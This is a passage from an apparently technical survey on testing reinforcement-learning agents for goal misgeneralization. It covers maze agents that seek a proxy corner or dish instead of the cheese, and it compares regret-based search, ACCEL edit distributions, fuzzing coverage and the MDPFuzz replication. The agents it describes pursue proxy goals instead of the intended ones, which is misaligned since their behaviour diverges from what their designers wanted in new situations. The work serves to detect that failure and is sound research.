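Even exact regret can't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. To justify calling their agents' failures goal misgeneralization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the finished agents under the proxy goal, which they never used in training. Under this score, a mouse in the cheese-in-the-corner game got 1 the first time it entered the corner. Where agents did badly under the true goal, they tended to do well under the proxy.

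For a maze with the cheese reachable and away from the corner, the two scores give four combinations:

| | Corner reached | Corner missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese reached** | The mouse may value either or both | Suggests the right goal |
| **Cheese missed** | Suggests the wrong goal | Suggests incapacity |

Each entry only suggests what the mouse's goal is. A corner-seeking mouse could come across the cheese on its way to the corner, and because eating the cheese ends the run, the record would look like that of a well-trained mouse. A tester can avoid this by placing the cheese well off the shortest route to the corner.

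A mouse that wandered at random would also reach the corner sometimes, so the evidence for a wrong goal is strongest when the mouse gets there quickly, in many different mazes, and much more often than a random walker would.

A mouse that reaches neither the cheese nor the corner may be incapable, or it may be competently pursuing a third goal that nobody thought to score. When Langosco and colleagues let CoinRun agents pass through the wall at the end of the level, the agents kept going, which counted against the natural guess that their goal was to reach the wall. One possible control for incapacity is to put the cheese back in the corner and leave the maze's walls and the mouse's start unchanged. If the mouse now solves the maze, it can at least navigate that layout, so incapacity becomes a less likely explanation for the earlier failure.

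A game's rules can make the results easier to interpret. In the game where the proxy is a dish that usually holds the cheese, a run ends when the mouse reaches either object. When the dish and the cheese are apart, the mouse can't collect both, so the ambiguous top-left combination can't occur.

In Keys and Chests, the proxy was harder to specify because even a well-trained mouse needs keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The distinguishing levels had at most three chests to open, so an average above three suggested that the mouse was collecting keys for their own sake.

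Regret can flag a failure without any guess about the agent's goal, so it makes sense to search by regret first. The high-regret runs can then be scored under several candidate proxies, since a proxy score can explain a failure only if someone has guessed the proxy. A high score under one of them would be evidence about the goal. If all the scores were low, the agent might be incapable, or it might be pursuing a goal nobody had guessed.

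### Comparing agents

Testers of ordinary software often don't know the correct output for an input. *Differential testing* avoids the problem by giving the same input to two programs that should behave alike and looking for differences. Kang and colleagues' validation policies are an example. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, use a second agent to find faults as well as to confirm them. Their tool, Delta, works in three stages:

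1. Fuzz the agent for crashes and record all its runs.
2. Train a "challenger" agent on those records, without any further access to the environment.
3. Make small changes to the starting conditions, run both agents from each new start, and report a fault wherever the challenger earns more.

The challenger's return in effect replaces the unknown best return in the regret formula. It doesn't have to be a better agent overall. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height, the challengers from the most effective training method averaged −84.2, slightly worse than the tested agent's −81.3. They nevertheless beat it from an average of 5,450 starts per two-hour session, spread over about 467 distinct regions of the space of starts. (Any margin counted, however small, so many of these faults may be trivial.)

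He et al. also argue that if the challenger can't beat the agent, the agent must be close to optimal, but this doesn't follow when the agent's goal has misgeneralized. If a mouse has learned to seek the corner, hardly any of its recorded runs reach cheese placed elsewhere, so a challenger trained on those records has little chance to learn that such cheese earns a reward. The most effective training method, BCQ, also keeps the challenger close to actions that appear in the records. The challenger could therefore learn the same wrong goal as the agent, in which case Delta would report nothing.

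Delta also needs the true reward function to decide which agent did better. Without it, a tester can still compare where the agents go. Delta already calculates the fraction of regions on the tested agent's path that the challenger also visited, but it uses this number to guide the search, not to declare faults. This restriction is sensible because two good agents can take different routes to the same place.

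Different destinations are more informative than different routes. If two separately trained mice end up in different places in the same maze, a person can judge from the maze which one is right. If both run to the corner, the comparison reveals nothing. Two agents with the same goal can also end up in different places by chance. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) identifies randomness as the main obstacle to differential testing in this field, and it compares results statistically over repeated trials.

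### Comparing related levels

*Metamorphic testing* needs only one agent. It checks whether the agent's behaviour in two related situations fits a rule that holds for any correct behaviour. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates the idea with a program that computes factorials. The program's answer for n + 1 should be n + 1 times its answer for n, so a tester can catch an error without knowing either correct answer.

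Eniser, Gros and colleagues applied this to policies in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), on the principle that a policy shouldn't do worse when a task becomes easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) reports that they tried it on three Atari-like games, using hand-designed rules to make obstacles easier to avoid. It also shows how to construct such tests automatically in classical planning, where deciding directly whether a policy is suboptimal in a given state is as hard as optimal planning.

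The rule also gives a lower bound on regret. Let level t be an easier version of level s, so that the best return in t is at least as high as the best return in s. If the policy π does worse in t, then

V(π; t) < V(π; s) ≤ max V(π′; s) ≤ max V(π′; t)

The agent's success in the harder level s shows that the easier level t was solvable. Its regret in t is therefore at least V(π; s) − V(π; t), and we can calculate this bound without computing the maximum value achievable in t.

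Removing a wall from a maze could expose a misgeneralized goal. Suppose the only route to the corner passes the cheese, so a corner-seeking mouse eats it on the way. Removing a wall can't make the cheese harder to reach, but it might open a shorter route to the corner that bypasses the cheese. If the mouse takes that route and misses the cheese, it has done worse in a maze that is no harder. A mouse that seeks the cheese but navigates poorly might also miss it because the new layout confused it, so the tester would still have to check where the mouse went.

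Other rules need no reward function. If a tester rotates a maze by 90 degrees, a mouse that wants the cheese should finish at the cheese's new position, while a mouse that wants the top-left corner would still head for the top left. However, a mouse that wants the dish would also pass this test, because the dish rotates with everything else. *Gimitest* (2026) warns that, in general, obeying metamorphic rules is necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

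A tester can check for both proxies by moving only the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze, differing only in the cheese's position, and mapped how much return an agent earned in each. The maps revealed blind spots, positions where agents did not reliably collect the cheese. A tester without a reward function could instead record where the mouse stopped. If it stopped in the same place wherever the cheese was, it was not pursuing the cheese, and whatever was at that place would be the first candidate for its proxy goal.

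## How to change an environment: the design of edits

A tester who moves only the cheese will soon expose a mouse that runs to the corner. An automatic search will do so only if its edits can move the cheese, so the choice of edits limits which wrong goals the search can reveal. Developers of fuzzers face the same choice with files and have tried many approaches.

### How fuzzers change files

*Binary fuzzing strategies* (2014), a post about AFL's design, explains that a fuzzer reaches little new code if its changes to a file are too small, but that the program rejects most of the files early on if the changes are too drastic. AFL makes small, orderly changes before larger random ones. According to AFL++'s documentation, the orderly changes also tend to leave only a small difference between a file that crashes the program and one that doesn't, which makes the cause of the crash easier to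 find.

If changing part of a file doesn't affect the program's path, AFL may skip that part for the rest of the orderly stage. For wordy text formats, this can cut the number of runs by 10–40% with little loss of coverage.

Random changes rarely get past a check for one exact value, such as a test that a four-byte field equals 0xdeadbeef. A *dictionary* is a list of such values that the user supplies or a tool extracts from the program's code. The fuzzer inserts these values at random places in the file. If only one of 1,000 possible places is right, this takes about 1,000 tries with the correct value.

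*Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) compared nine fuzzers on 21 real programs, running each for 24 hours. Fuzzers with dictionaries reached 7.9–10.9% more distinct jumps on average than those without. AFL with a dictionary averaged 5,094 jumps, slightly more than the 5,067 of QSYM, which uses a logic solver to work out what a branch requires. Wu and colleagues then gave each input file its own dictionary, containing only the constants that the program tests for equality along that file's path. This approach reached 16.1% more jumps than the best fuzzer in their comparison, so it helps to know which values matter to a particular input.

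*Redqueen: Fuzzing with Input-to-State Correspondence* describes a way to find both where to edit a file and what value to put there. Parts of a file often reach the program's memory almost unchanged. If the program compares 0x1a2b3c4d with 0xdeadbeef, and the first number also appears in the file, the fuzzer can overwrite it there with the second. In a file full of zeros, a zero in the comparison could have come from anywhere, so Redqueen first replaces bytes with random values to make coincidental matches unlikely, as *WEIZZ* (2019) explains. AFL++ has its own version, CmpLog, which stores the values from the last 256 times each comparison ran, according to *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022).

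Compilers and databases need a different approach because they reject nearly all randomly altered text. *Grammar-aware* fuzzers follow the rules of the input language when they make changes, so the result still parses. But as Lin, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *R1-Fuzz*, it may not make sense. For example, it may use a variable it never defines. Their fuzzer gives a small language model the code leading to a branch that no input has reached and asks for an input that would reach it. They trained the model with rewards based on how close its inputs came to the target branch.

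A fuzzer can also learn which kind of change to make. In *FuzzerGym*, Drozd and Wagner (2018) trained a neural network to choose among the 13 mutation operators of libFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer, and rewarded it for covering new lines of code. The network achieved higher average coverage than libFuzzer's random choice on four of five benchmark programs. Each decision took milliseconds, while a run of the program took microseconds, so they let the fuzzer keep working while the network decided. The delay would matter less for agents, whose own networks already make each run slow.

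Learned editing has had less success with levels. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained an editor to produce mazes with high estimated regret. The resulting agents solved 74% of test mazes on average, compared with 79% for agents trained with random edits. The standard errors were about four percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show that either method is better. In a search over settings, the learned editor did better in the lava grid and random edits did better in mazes.

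Some of the other techniques have natural counterparts. For example, a maze editor that never walls off the cheese would be like a grammar-aware fuzzer. Redqueen's technique is harder to transfer. An agent's neural network has no instruction that compares the cheese's position with a stored value, so a tester can't read off the position that the agent is looking for.

### Does a small edit change regret only a little?

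According to Parker-Holder and colleagues, a key assumption of ACCEL is that regret varies smoothly between a level and a slightly edited version of it. If so, one high-regret level could lead to a batch of others.

This is plausible when regret comes from a lack of skill. In one of their environments, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground, and each edit adds or subtracts a fixed amount from one of eight parameters. An edit might make the tallest stump 0.2 units higher, in a range that goes up to 5. A robot that can barely clear the old stump will probably have only slightly more trouble with the new one.

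When an agent has a wrong goal, a single edit can raise its regret sharply. A mouse that always takes a shortest route to the corner and then stays there has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner. If an edit moves the cheese to a side passage 10 steps from the mouse's start, the best possible return is 0.999⁹, or about 0.99. The mouse gets nothing, so its regret rises from 0 to about 0.99.

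As long as the cheese stays in the corner, changing the walls or the mouse's starting position can't reveal that the mouse is seeking the corner rather than the cheese. If the mouse can reach the corner, its shortest route there is also the shortest route to the cheese. If it can't, no policy can earn any reward. The mouse's regret is zero in both cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to classify every level with the cheese in the corner as non-distinguishing.

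Regret in this example is therefore flat almost everywhere, but it jumps where the cheese leaves the mouse's route. The smoothness assumption holds on both sides of the jump. Once the cheese is in the side passage, most changes to the walls leave regret near 0.99, so ACCEL can make many useful copies of that level through small edits. But on the low side, nothing indicates which edits lead toward the jump, so small edits are poor at finding the first such level.

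Real agents may be less extreme. An agent that has partly learned to seek cheese might collect it near the corner but not elsewhere, so regret would increase with the cheese's distance from the corner. Parker-Holder and colleagues also show that small edits can change what the agent needs to do even without a proxy goal. Three of their mazes came from the same parent and looked similar from the start. In one, the agent could reach the goal by going up or left. In another the goal was to the left, and in the third a wall blocked the left-hand path. They suggest that this variety helps training by preventing overfitting. An agent that always went left could therefore have very different regrets in closely related levels.

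### Three games and three training methods

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of training agents when distinguishing levels are rare. *Domain randomization*, the ordinary method, trains on levels sampled at random from a fixed mix. The other two, PLR and ACCEL, are regret-based and draw their new levels from the same mix.

All three games use a 13 × 13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, and a run lasts at most 128 steps. Each game has one generator for ordinary levels and a second for mostly distinguishing ones. In Cheese in the Corner, the second generator puts the cheese anywhere. In Cheese on a Dish, it places the cheese and the dish independently, and in Keys and Chests, it supplies 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests. Agents trained for 200 million steps in the cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers varied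 α, the share of training levels from the second generator, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1. After training, they measured each agent's average return on 256 levels from the second generator.

ACCEL made 12 random edits to a level at a time. In the main experiments, edits to the cheese games could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but not move the cheese or the dish. In Keys and Chests, they could also move a key or a chest, but not change how many there were. ACCEL could therefore make variations of a distinguishing level, but it couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

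The table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be for agents to learn the right goal. "Estimated regret" refers to the max-latest estimator and "exact regret" to the oracle-latest one.

| Training method | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |
| ACCEL, estimated regret | 1% or less | Less than 1% | Worse than domain randomization |
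| ACCEL, exact regret | 0.001%, the smallest nonzero share tested | 0.001% | 0.001% |

PLR with either kind of regret also learned the right goal in Cheese in the Corner when 1% of levels were distinguishing. Overall, PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods. Every method depended on the mix to some extent, because the regret-based methods trained on fewer distinguishing levels as α fell and had none to store or copy when α was zero.

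The result for ACCEL with exact regret is striking given how few distinguishing levels it probably encountered. Each training batch covered 256 levels and 32,768 steps, so 200 million steps come to about 1.56 million levels. ACCEL generated about one new batch for every batch it trained on. If one generated level in 100,000 was distinguishing, ACCEL would have encountered only about 16 during training. (This rough calculation uses the paper's settings and assumes that every level in a batch was different.) Domain randomization would also have encountered about 16, but it trained on each one without returning to it.

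Copying explains how ACCEL could achieve so much with so few distinguishing levels. Suppose each distinguishing level in its buffer produces one new distinguishing copy per round, and the buffer keeps them all. Their number would then double every round, so a single level could fill the buffer's 4,096 places in 12 rounds. Real growth would be slower, since ACCEL doesn't replay every level in each round and the agent's regret falls as it learns. PLR can replay a rare level many times but can't make variations on it.

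The regret-based methods also took longer to train, about 80 minutes per run in the cheese games compared with 40 for domain randomization, because they run the agent in some levels without training on them. The extra time doesn't explain their advantage, at least in Cheese on a Dish. There, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization to 1,500 million steps, 7.5 times the usual length. At a share of one in 1,000, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing, but at lower shares domain randomization still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

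In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one type of object. The researchers marked the cheese in one grid but the dish in six identical ones, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they marked the dish in only one grid, all the methods were somewhat robust even at small values of α. Adding copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail, so the thresholds in the table depend partly on how prominent the proxy is to the agent. The extra copies made almost no difference to how strongly the regret-based methods favoured distinguishing levels.

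In another variation, the rare distinguishing levels had the cheese only in a small region around the corner, while the test levels had it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods still picked out the distinguishing levels, and in some cases the agent learned the right goal. Training on levels that move the cheese only a short way from the corner can therefore sometimes correct the agent's behaviour when the cheese is much further away.

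### Four ways to edit a level

The main experiments gave ACCEL's edits no way to create a distinguishing level from an ordinary one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what happens when this restriction changes. They compared four *edit distributions*, or rules for choosing the 12 edits, which in Cheese in the Corner work as follows:

- **Identity** edits change only walls and the mouse's start. This is the version in the main experiments.
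- **Constant** edits make 11 such changes and then place the cheese afresh. The cheese goes to a random square with probability α and to the corner otherwise.
- **Binomial** edits give each of the 12 changes a 1/12 chance of placing the cheese afresh in the same way. Otherwise the change affects only the walls or the mouse's start.
- **Unrestricted** edits make 11 changes to walls or the mouse's start and then move the cheese to a random square, whatever α is.

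With binomial edits, the chance that at least one of the 12 changes affects the cheese is 1 − (11/12)¹², or about 0.65. Only the last such change matters, and it puts the cheese on a random square with probability α. An edited non-distinguishing level therefore becomes distinguishing with probability about 0.65α. When α is 0.001, this happens to about one edited level in 1,500.

The same reasoning gives the other entries in this table, which was calculated for this comparison and isn't in the paper. Here α is 0.001, and any level with the cheese outside the corner counts as distinguishing, as it did for the researchers.

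| Edit distribution | Chance that a non-distinguishing level becomes distinguishing | Chance that a distinguishing level stays distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Binomial | 0.00065 | 0.35 |
| Unrestricted | About 0.99 | About 0.99 |

Among the three restricted versions, identity edits worked best, followed by binomial edits and then constant edits. This matches the order of the last column, not the one before it. Constant edits create new distinguishing levels more often than the other two, but only as often as the random generator does, so they add little. They also spoil 999 copies out of 1,000. The original level can stay in the buffer, so a spoiled copy wastes time but doesn't lose the discovery. When α is above zero, the generator eventually supplies a few distinguishing levels, and how well the edits preserve them matters most.

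When α is zero, there are no distinguishing levels to preserve, so the restricted versions can't produce any. With both regret estimators, unrestricted edits still filled the buffer with distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that ACCEL can prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original training mix has no distinguishing levels, if its edits can introduce them.

This confirms that access to the right edit matters, but it is little evidence of how much the regret-guided search contributed. In Cheese in the Corner, unrestricted edits put the cheese outside the corner about 99% of the time, and domain randomization had learned the right goal when such levels made up only about 10% of training. So training on a random selection of the edited levels might have worked just as well. A harder test would mix the useful edit with many useless ones.

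### Must the designer already suspect the proxy?

A sceptic could object that the researchers already knew the proxy was the corner when they made the unrestricted edits, so they knew that moving the cheese would expose it. A designer who suspects the corner doesn't need a search, because they can move the cheese in the training levels, just as Langosco and colleagues fixed CoinRun by moving the coin.

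The objection holds for this experiment but is too strong as a general claim. Parker-Holder and colleagues had no proxy goal in mind when they designed ACCEL's maze edits, yet those edits could move the goal as well as the walls. In their lava grid, the edits were supposed to change only the obstacles, but if a new obstacle landed on the goal, the software moved the goal to a random place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to deliberately prevent edits from moving the goal to simulate a designer with more limited tools.

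A designer could therefore let the editor change each object independently, without guessing which one matters. Not knowing this is only a modest handicap if a single change is enough. Suppose a level has 20 features, one of them the cheese's position, and each of 12 edits changes one randomly chosen feature. The chance that at least one edit moves the cheese is 1 − (19/20)¹², or about 46%. With 100 features it is about 11%, still more than 150 times the binomial figure in the table.

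The search takes even longer if several features must change together. If exposing the wrong goal requires changes to two particular features out of 100, the chance that 12 edits include both is only about 1.2%. It would then help a lot to recognize and keep levels in which one of the two had already changed. Making more edits at once would also help, but it would make the failure harder to explain. If the mouse goes wrong after a single change, the tester knows the cause, but after 12 changes the tester has to undo them one at a time to find out which mattered.

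Moving objects isn't enough in Keys and Chests, where the proxy depends on how many keys and chests a level contains. An editor could move every key and chest to a new square and still have 3 keys and 10 chests. It would need edits that add and remove objects, much as a fuzzer inserts and deletes bytes. Getting from 3 keys and 10 chests to 10 keys and 3 chests would take 14 such edits, two more than ACCEL made at a time. But the search might not have to make them all in one step. A mouse that overvalues keys could lose a little more reward with each extra key and missing chest, so regret might rise gradually here.

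Another reply is to derive the edits from the training levels. The designer could describe each level as a list of features, find pairs that nearly always occur together, and create levels that separate them. With 20 features there are only 190 pairs to check. In Cheese on a Dish, this would identify the cheese and the dish as a pair, and the editor could move one without the other. Nobody would need to know which of them the agent was following, because regret would be high only if it was following the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test this approach, but it resembles the way a fuzzer's dictionary can be extracted automatically from a program's code.

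The tester could then compare the agent's route before and after each separation. AFL skips parts of a file that have no effect on the program, but a tester looking for wrong goals should pay special attention to changes that have no effect, such as when the cheese moves and the mouse's route stays the same.

Both replies share a weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as a feature. An editor that can move objects but not recolour them would never separate a yellow gem's colour from its shape. The coloured spheres of Shah and colleagues are a harder case, because the agent had learned to follow an expert bot that always visited the spheres in the right order. Even if an editor moved every sphere and obstacle, the expert would still lead the agent along a correct route. The wrong goal would show only if the editor could also change the expert's behaviour.

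## Whether coverage guides a search to faults

A search can't keep every level its edits produce, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to build on. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code. The case for this rule rests on four premises (the list is new here, although fuzzing papers often state its first item):

1. A bug can't show itself unless the faulty code runs.
2. Code has countable parts, so a fuzzer can tell when a run has reached a new one.
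3. An input that reaches a new part is a stepping stone to parts that lie deeper.
4. Recording which parts ran costs little compared with running the program.

Even if all four hold, new coverage doesn't guarantee new bugs. A line that divides one number by another fails only when the divisor is zero, so a test that divides by 2 covers the line without exposing the fault. Finding out how well coverage works as a guide therefore takes experiments.

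### Ordinary programs

Researchers have long disagreed about how closely a test suite's coverage tracks its ability to find bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, took five large Java programs and drew random subsets of each program's developer-written tests, with 1,000 subsets of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on) and 31,000 in all. They then created thousands of faulty versions of each program by automatically making small changes, such as altering a constant or reversing a condition, and counted how many each subset detected.

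Test subsets with higher coverage detected more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than a record of which statements ran. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding the under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target.

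This result is contested. According to *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, objected to how the study grouped test suites by size and found a very strong correlation in their own experiments. Böhme and colleagues also found a very strong correlation when they studied fuzzers, which found more bugs as they covered more code. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours at a time. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which automatic sorting and two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

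However, the fuzzer with the most coverage did not reliably find the most bugs. Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was 0.38 after an hour and 0.49 after a day. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with more coverage found fewer bugs in 10–15% of programs.

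Coverage and bug counts can be strongly correlated and still agree only moderately on how to rank fuzzers. Similarly, students who study longer generally get better marks, but ranking them by hours of study needn't give the same order as ranking them by marks, partly because luck affects an exam. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, suspected that luck also affected the bug counts. They repeatedly split the programs into two random halves and ranked the fuzzers separately on each half. The bug rankings from the two halves agreed only weakly, and a coverage ranking from one half was a better predictor of the bug ranking on the other. In Magma, a set of programs into which researchers have put back 138 known bugs, the two measures predicted equally well.

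For ordinary programs, coverage is a reasonable measure of how good a fuzzer is, and some of its apparent disagreement with bug counts comes from noise in those counts. But measuring a fuzzer by its coverage is different from using coverage to choose its seeds. None of the ten fuzzers that Böhme and colleagues compared was blind, so their study can't show how many bugs the guidance added. The AFL++ documentation's test on GNU patch compared guided and blind fuzzing, but it counted jumps in the code rather than bugs.

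The dispute over test-suite size also matters for any search on a fixed budget. Measuring coverage takes time that could be used to run more tests, so it is worthwhile only if it helps the search find more faults than those extra tests would.

### Neural networks

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. The code is mostly loops that multiply numbers by stored weights and add up the results, and a single input usually runs all of it.

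Measuring coverage by weights instead of lines of code helps little. In a dense layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, so nearly every weight takes part in every run. (Many networks replace negative sums with zero, and the weights leading out of a neuron at zero then have no effect on that input.) A fault can appear only if the weights responsible take part, but this rules out almost no inputs. A wrong goal also need not be confined to a few weights, the way a bug can be confined to one line.

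In 2017, Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed a substitute called *neuron coverage* in their paper *DeepXplore*. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

DeepXplore searched for inputs that raised this fraction while making several similar networks disagree. Neuron coverage treats neurons as the parts to be covered, but they may be too easy to cover. If each neuron exceeds the threshold on a random half of all inputs, the chance that a given neuron has never done so after ten inputs is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Coverage is then already about 99.9% and can hardly guide the search any further. A higher threshold would delay this, but someone would have to choose how high to set it.

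Counting combinations of active neurons has the opposite problem. A thousand neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on–off combinations, so almost every input would produce a new one and the search would keep nearly every input. (Both calculations are illustrations, not measurements of a real network.) Code coverage tends to avoid these extremes because programmers write separate branches for different kinds of input.

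In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues modified existing methods for generating misleading inputs so that the inputs would also raise neuron coverage. The resulting test suites detected fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the networks' answers to those inputs were skewed towards particular classes.

This finding concerned networks that respond to one input at a time. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper on testing agents, Tappler, Cano and colleagues acknowledged the doubts about neuron coverage and called for more research.

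Activations can still carry information about failures, even if the fraction of covered neurons doesn't. Pang and colleagues compared the neuron activations of five decision-making models during runs that led to crashes with those during normal runs. The two sets formed clearly separate clusters, while activations from randomly mutated starts mostly mixed with the normal ones. A detector built on these clusters scored above 0.78 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a network also receives different inputs when a car is about to hit a fence than when it is on an open road, so the activations may reflect the different situations rather than a fault in the network.

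### How MDPFuzz measures the novelty of a run

MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for agents by Pang and colleagues, measures coverage on the *trajectory*, the sequence of states the agent passes through. They decided against neuron coverage because it needs access to the network's internals and scores each input separately, whereas the states in a trajectory depend on one another.

Trajectories don't have countable parts the way code does. A car's position and speed can take endlessly many values, so practically every run is new in some detail. One solution is to measure the distance from each new run to every earlier one, but the computation time grows with the number of runs. In a test with the driving simulator CARLA, it rose from about 5 seconds with 100 stored runs to 157 seconds with 3,000.

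MDPFuzz instead estimates how densely the earlier runs fill the space of possible trajectories, and treats a run as novel if it falls where the density is low. The formula follows from an assumption called the *Markov property*, which is that the next state depends only on the present one and not on how the agent got there. The density of a whole trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁ is then the density of its first state multiplied by the density of each later state given the one before:

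d = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₘ₋₁ | sₘ₋₂)

The density of one state given another equals the density of the pair divided by the density of the earlier state, so

d = p(s₀) × ∏ [ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ) ]

where the product runs from t = 0 to m − 2. MDPFuzz therefore needs only two estimates, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states, however long the run is. For each it uses a *Gaussian mixture model*, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, and adjusts the curves slightly whenever it finds a novel run. Scoring a run in the CARLA test took 0.25 seconds, regardless of how many runs had come before.

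The fuzzer mutates only the start of a run, such as the positions of the cars. If the run doesn't crash, MDPFuzz keeps the new start as a seed when either of these holds:

- The density d is below a threshold, which Pang and colleagues set at 0.01.
- The agent's return is lower than it was from the start that the fuzzer mutated.

In the MDPFuzz example, a new run has a density of 0.008, so the fuzzer keeps the run's starting state and updates the density curves. This raises the density at that point to 0.048, and similar runs no longer count as novel. MDPFuzz thus combines a test for novelty, like AFL's, with a preference for levels where the agent does badly, like ACCEL's.

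The threshold is less meaningful than it looks. A density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1, and the formula multiplies 99 ratios together for a run of 100 states. Small differences at each step therefore move the result far above or below the threshold. With hypothetical ratios of 0.9 at every step, the product would be about 0.00003, and with ratios of 1.1 it would be about 12,500. The result also depends on the units, because measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres divides every ratio by 100.

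In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) observed the same behaviour in practice. Most of the values they calculated were close to either zero or infinity, and raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 made little difference to the number of faults found. The score can therefore separate novel runs from familiar ones, but it can't be used to rank novel runs by how novel they are.

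### The replication of MDPFuzz

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each model, with and without its coverage-based novelty test, and reported that it found more crashes with the test. On one model, a version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, it did about equally well with and without coverage for the first four hours. After that, it found hardly any new crashes without coverage and soon ran out of seeds, while with coverage it found another 37.

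When Mazouni and colleagues reran the original code, they found several errors. In a game where agents must cooperate to reach landmarks, the program stored the final states of runs as seeds instead of their starting states. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. The coverage-free version used for comparison was missing for every task except BipedalWalker, and there it still calculated the coverage score without using it. In a comparison, that wasted time would make the coverage-free version look worse than it was.

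With these errors fixed, the coverage-free version found more faults than MDPFuzz on three of the four tasks, all but CARLA. On those three tasks, it also completed the same number of tests in less than half the time.

Speed alone could have explained this result, so in the second experiment Mazouni and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 5,000 tests. They also rewrote the fuzzer from the published algorithm and added three tasks. They repeated each experiment five times, or three times for CARLA. The coverage-free version found 175% more faults than the coverage-guided one on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA, with no clear difference on the other five tasks. Both versions beat random testing on every task except Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, where all three methods did equally well.

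Calculating coverage also more than doubled the total running time on every task but CARLA, so the fuzzer spent longer calculating coverage than testing the agent. CARLA is so slow to simulate that the calculation added comparatively little. AFL can read its coverage map in microseconds, so it has no comparable delay. The premise that coverage takes relatively little time to calculate therefore holds for agents only when the simulator is slow.

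Poor settings don't seem to explain why coverage wasn't worthwhile. Mazouni and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the number of curves and the speed at which the curves adapt, and none made coverage worthwhile. The result for CARLA is less certain, because coverage helped with the original code and hurt with the rewritten version. The two versions differed in ways that could matter. For example, the original capped each ratio in the formula at 1 and updated its estimates with only a fraction of the states.

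Keeping seeds for their novelty may have hurt the search because all seeds share a limited number of tests. A fuzzer that keeps a start because the run was unusual will later use some of its tests to mutate that start, even if the agent was never in danger. The coverage-free version uses those tests on starts where the return has already fallen. This would explain how coverage could reduce the number of faults found with an equal number of tests, though the replication didn't isolate the mechanism.

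The comparison also favoured a search guided by return. Pang and colleagues designed MDPFuzz to find failures that lower the agent's return, and a falling return can lead the search towards a crash without coverage. In the maze where each edit moves the cheese by one square, the mouse's return provides no such guidance until the cheese is off the mouse's route. None of the seven tasks was built to include a proxy goal, so the replication is strong evidence against using this coverage score to find crashes but much weaker evidence against using novelty to find wrong goals.

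### Six methods compared

The benchmark by Kang and colleagues, published in July 2026, gave six methods 12 hours each on three tasks and repeated every experiment five times. Besides random testing and MDPFuzz, it included four methods that encourage variety in different ways:

- **QDFuzz** looks for failures that involve different kinds of behaviour.
- **G-Model** trains a generative model on normal test inputs and tunes it to produce starts that lead to novel final states.
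- **CureFuzz** trains one neural network to predict another's output, and treats a situation as novel if the prediction is poor.
- **SeqDivFuzz** stops a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs.

The table shows the average number of distinct crashes and, in brackets, the percentage of tests that produced one. Two crashes count as distinct if either the start or the trajectory differs, so distinct crashes may still be very similar.

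| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
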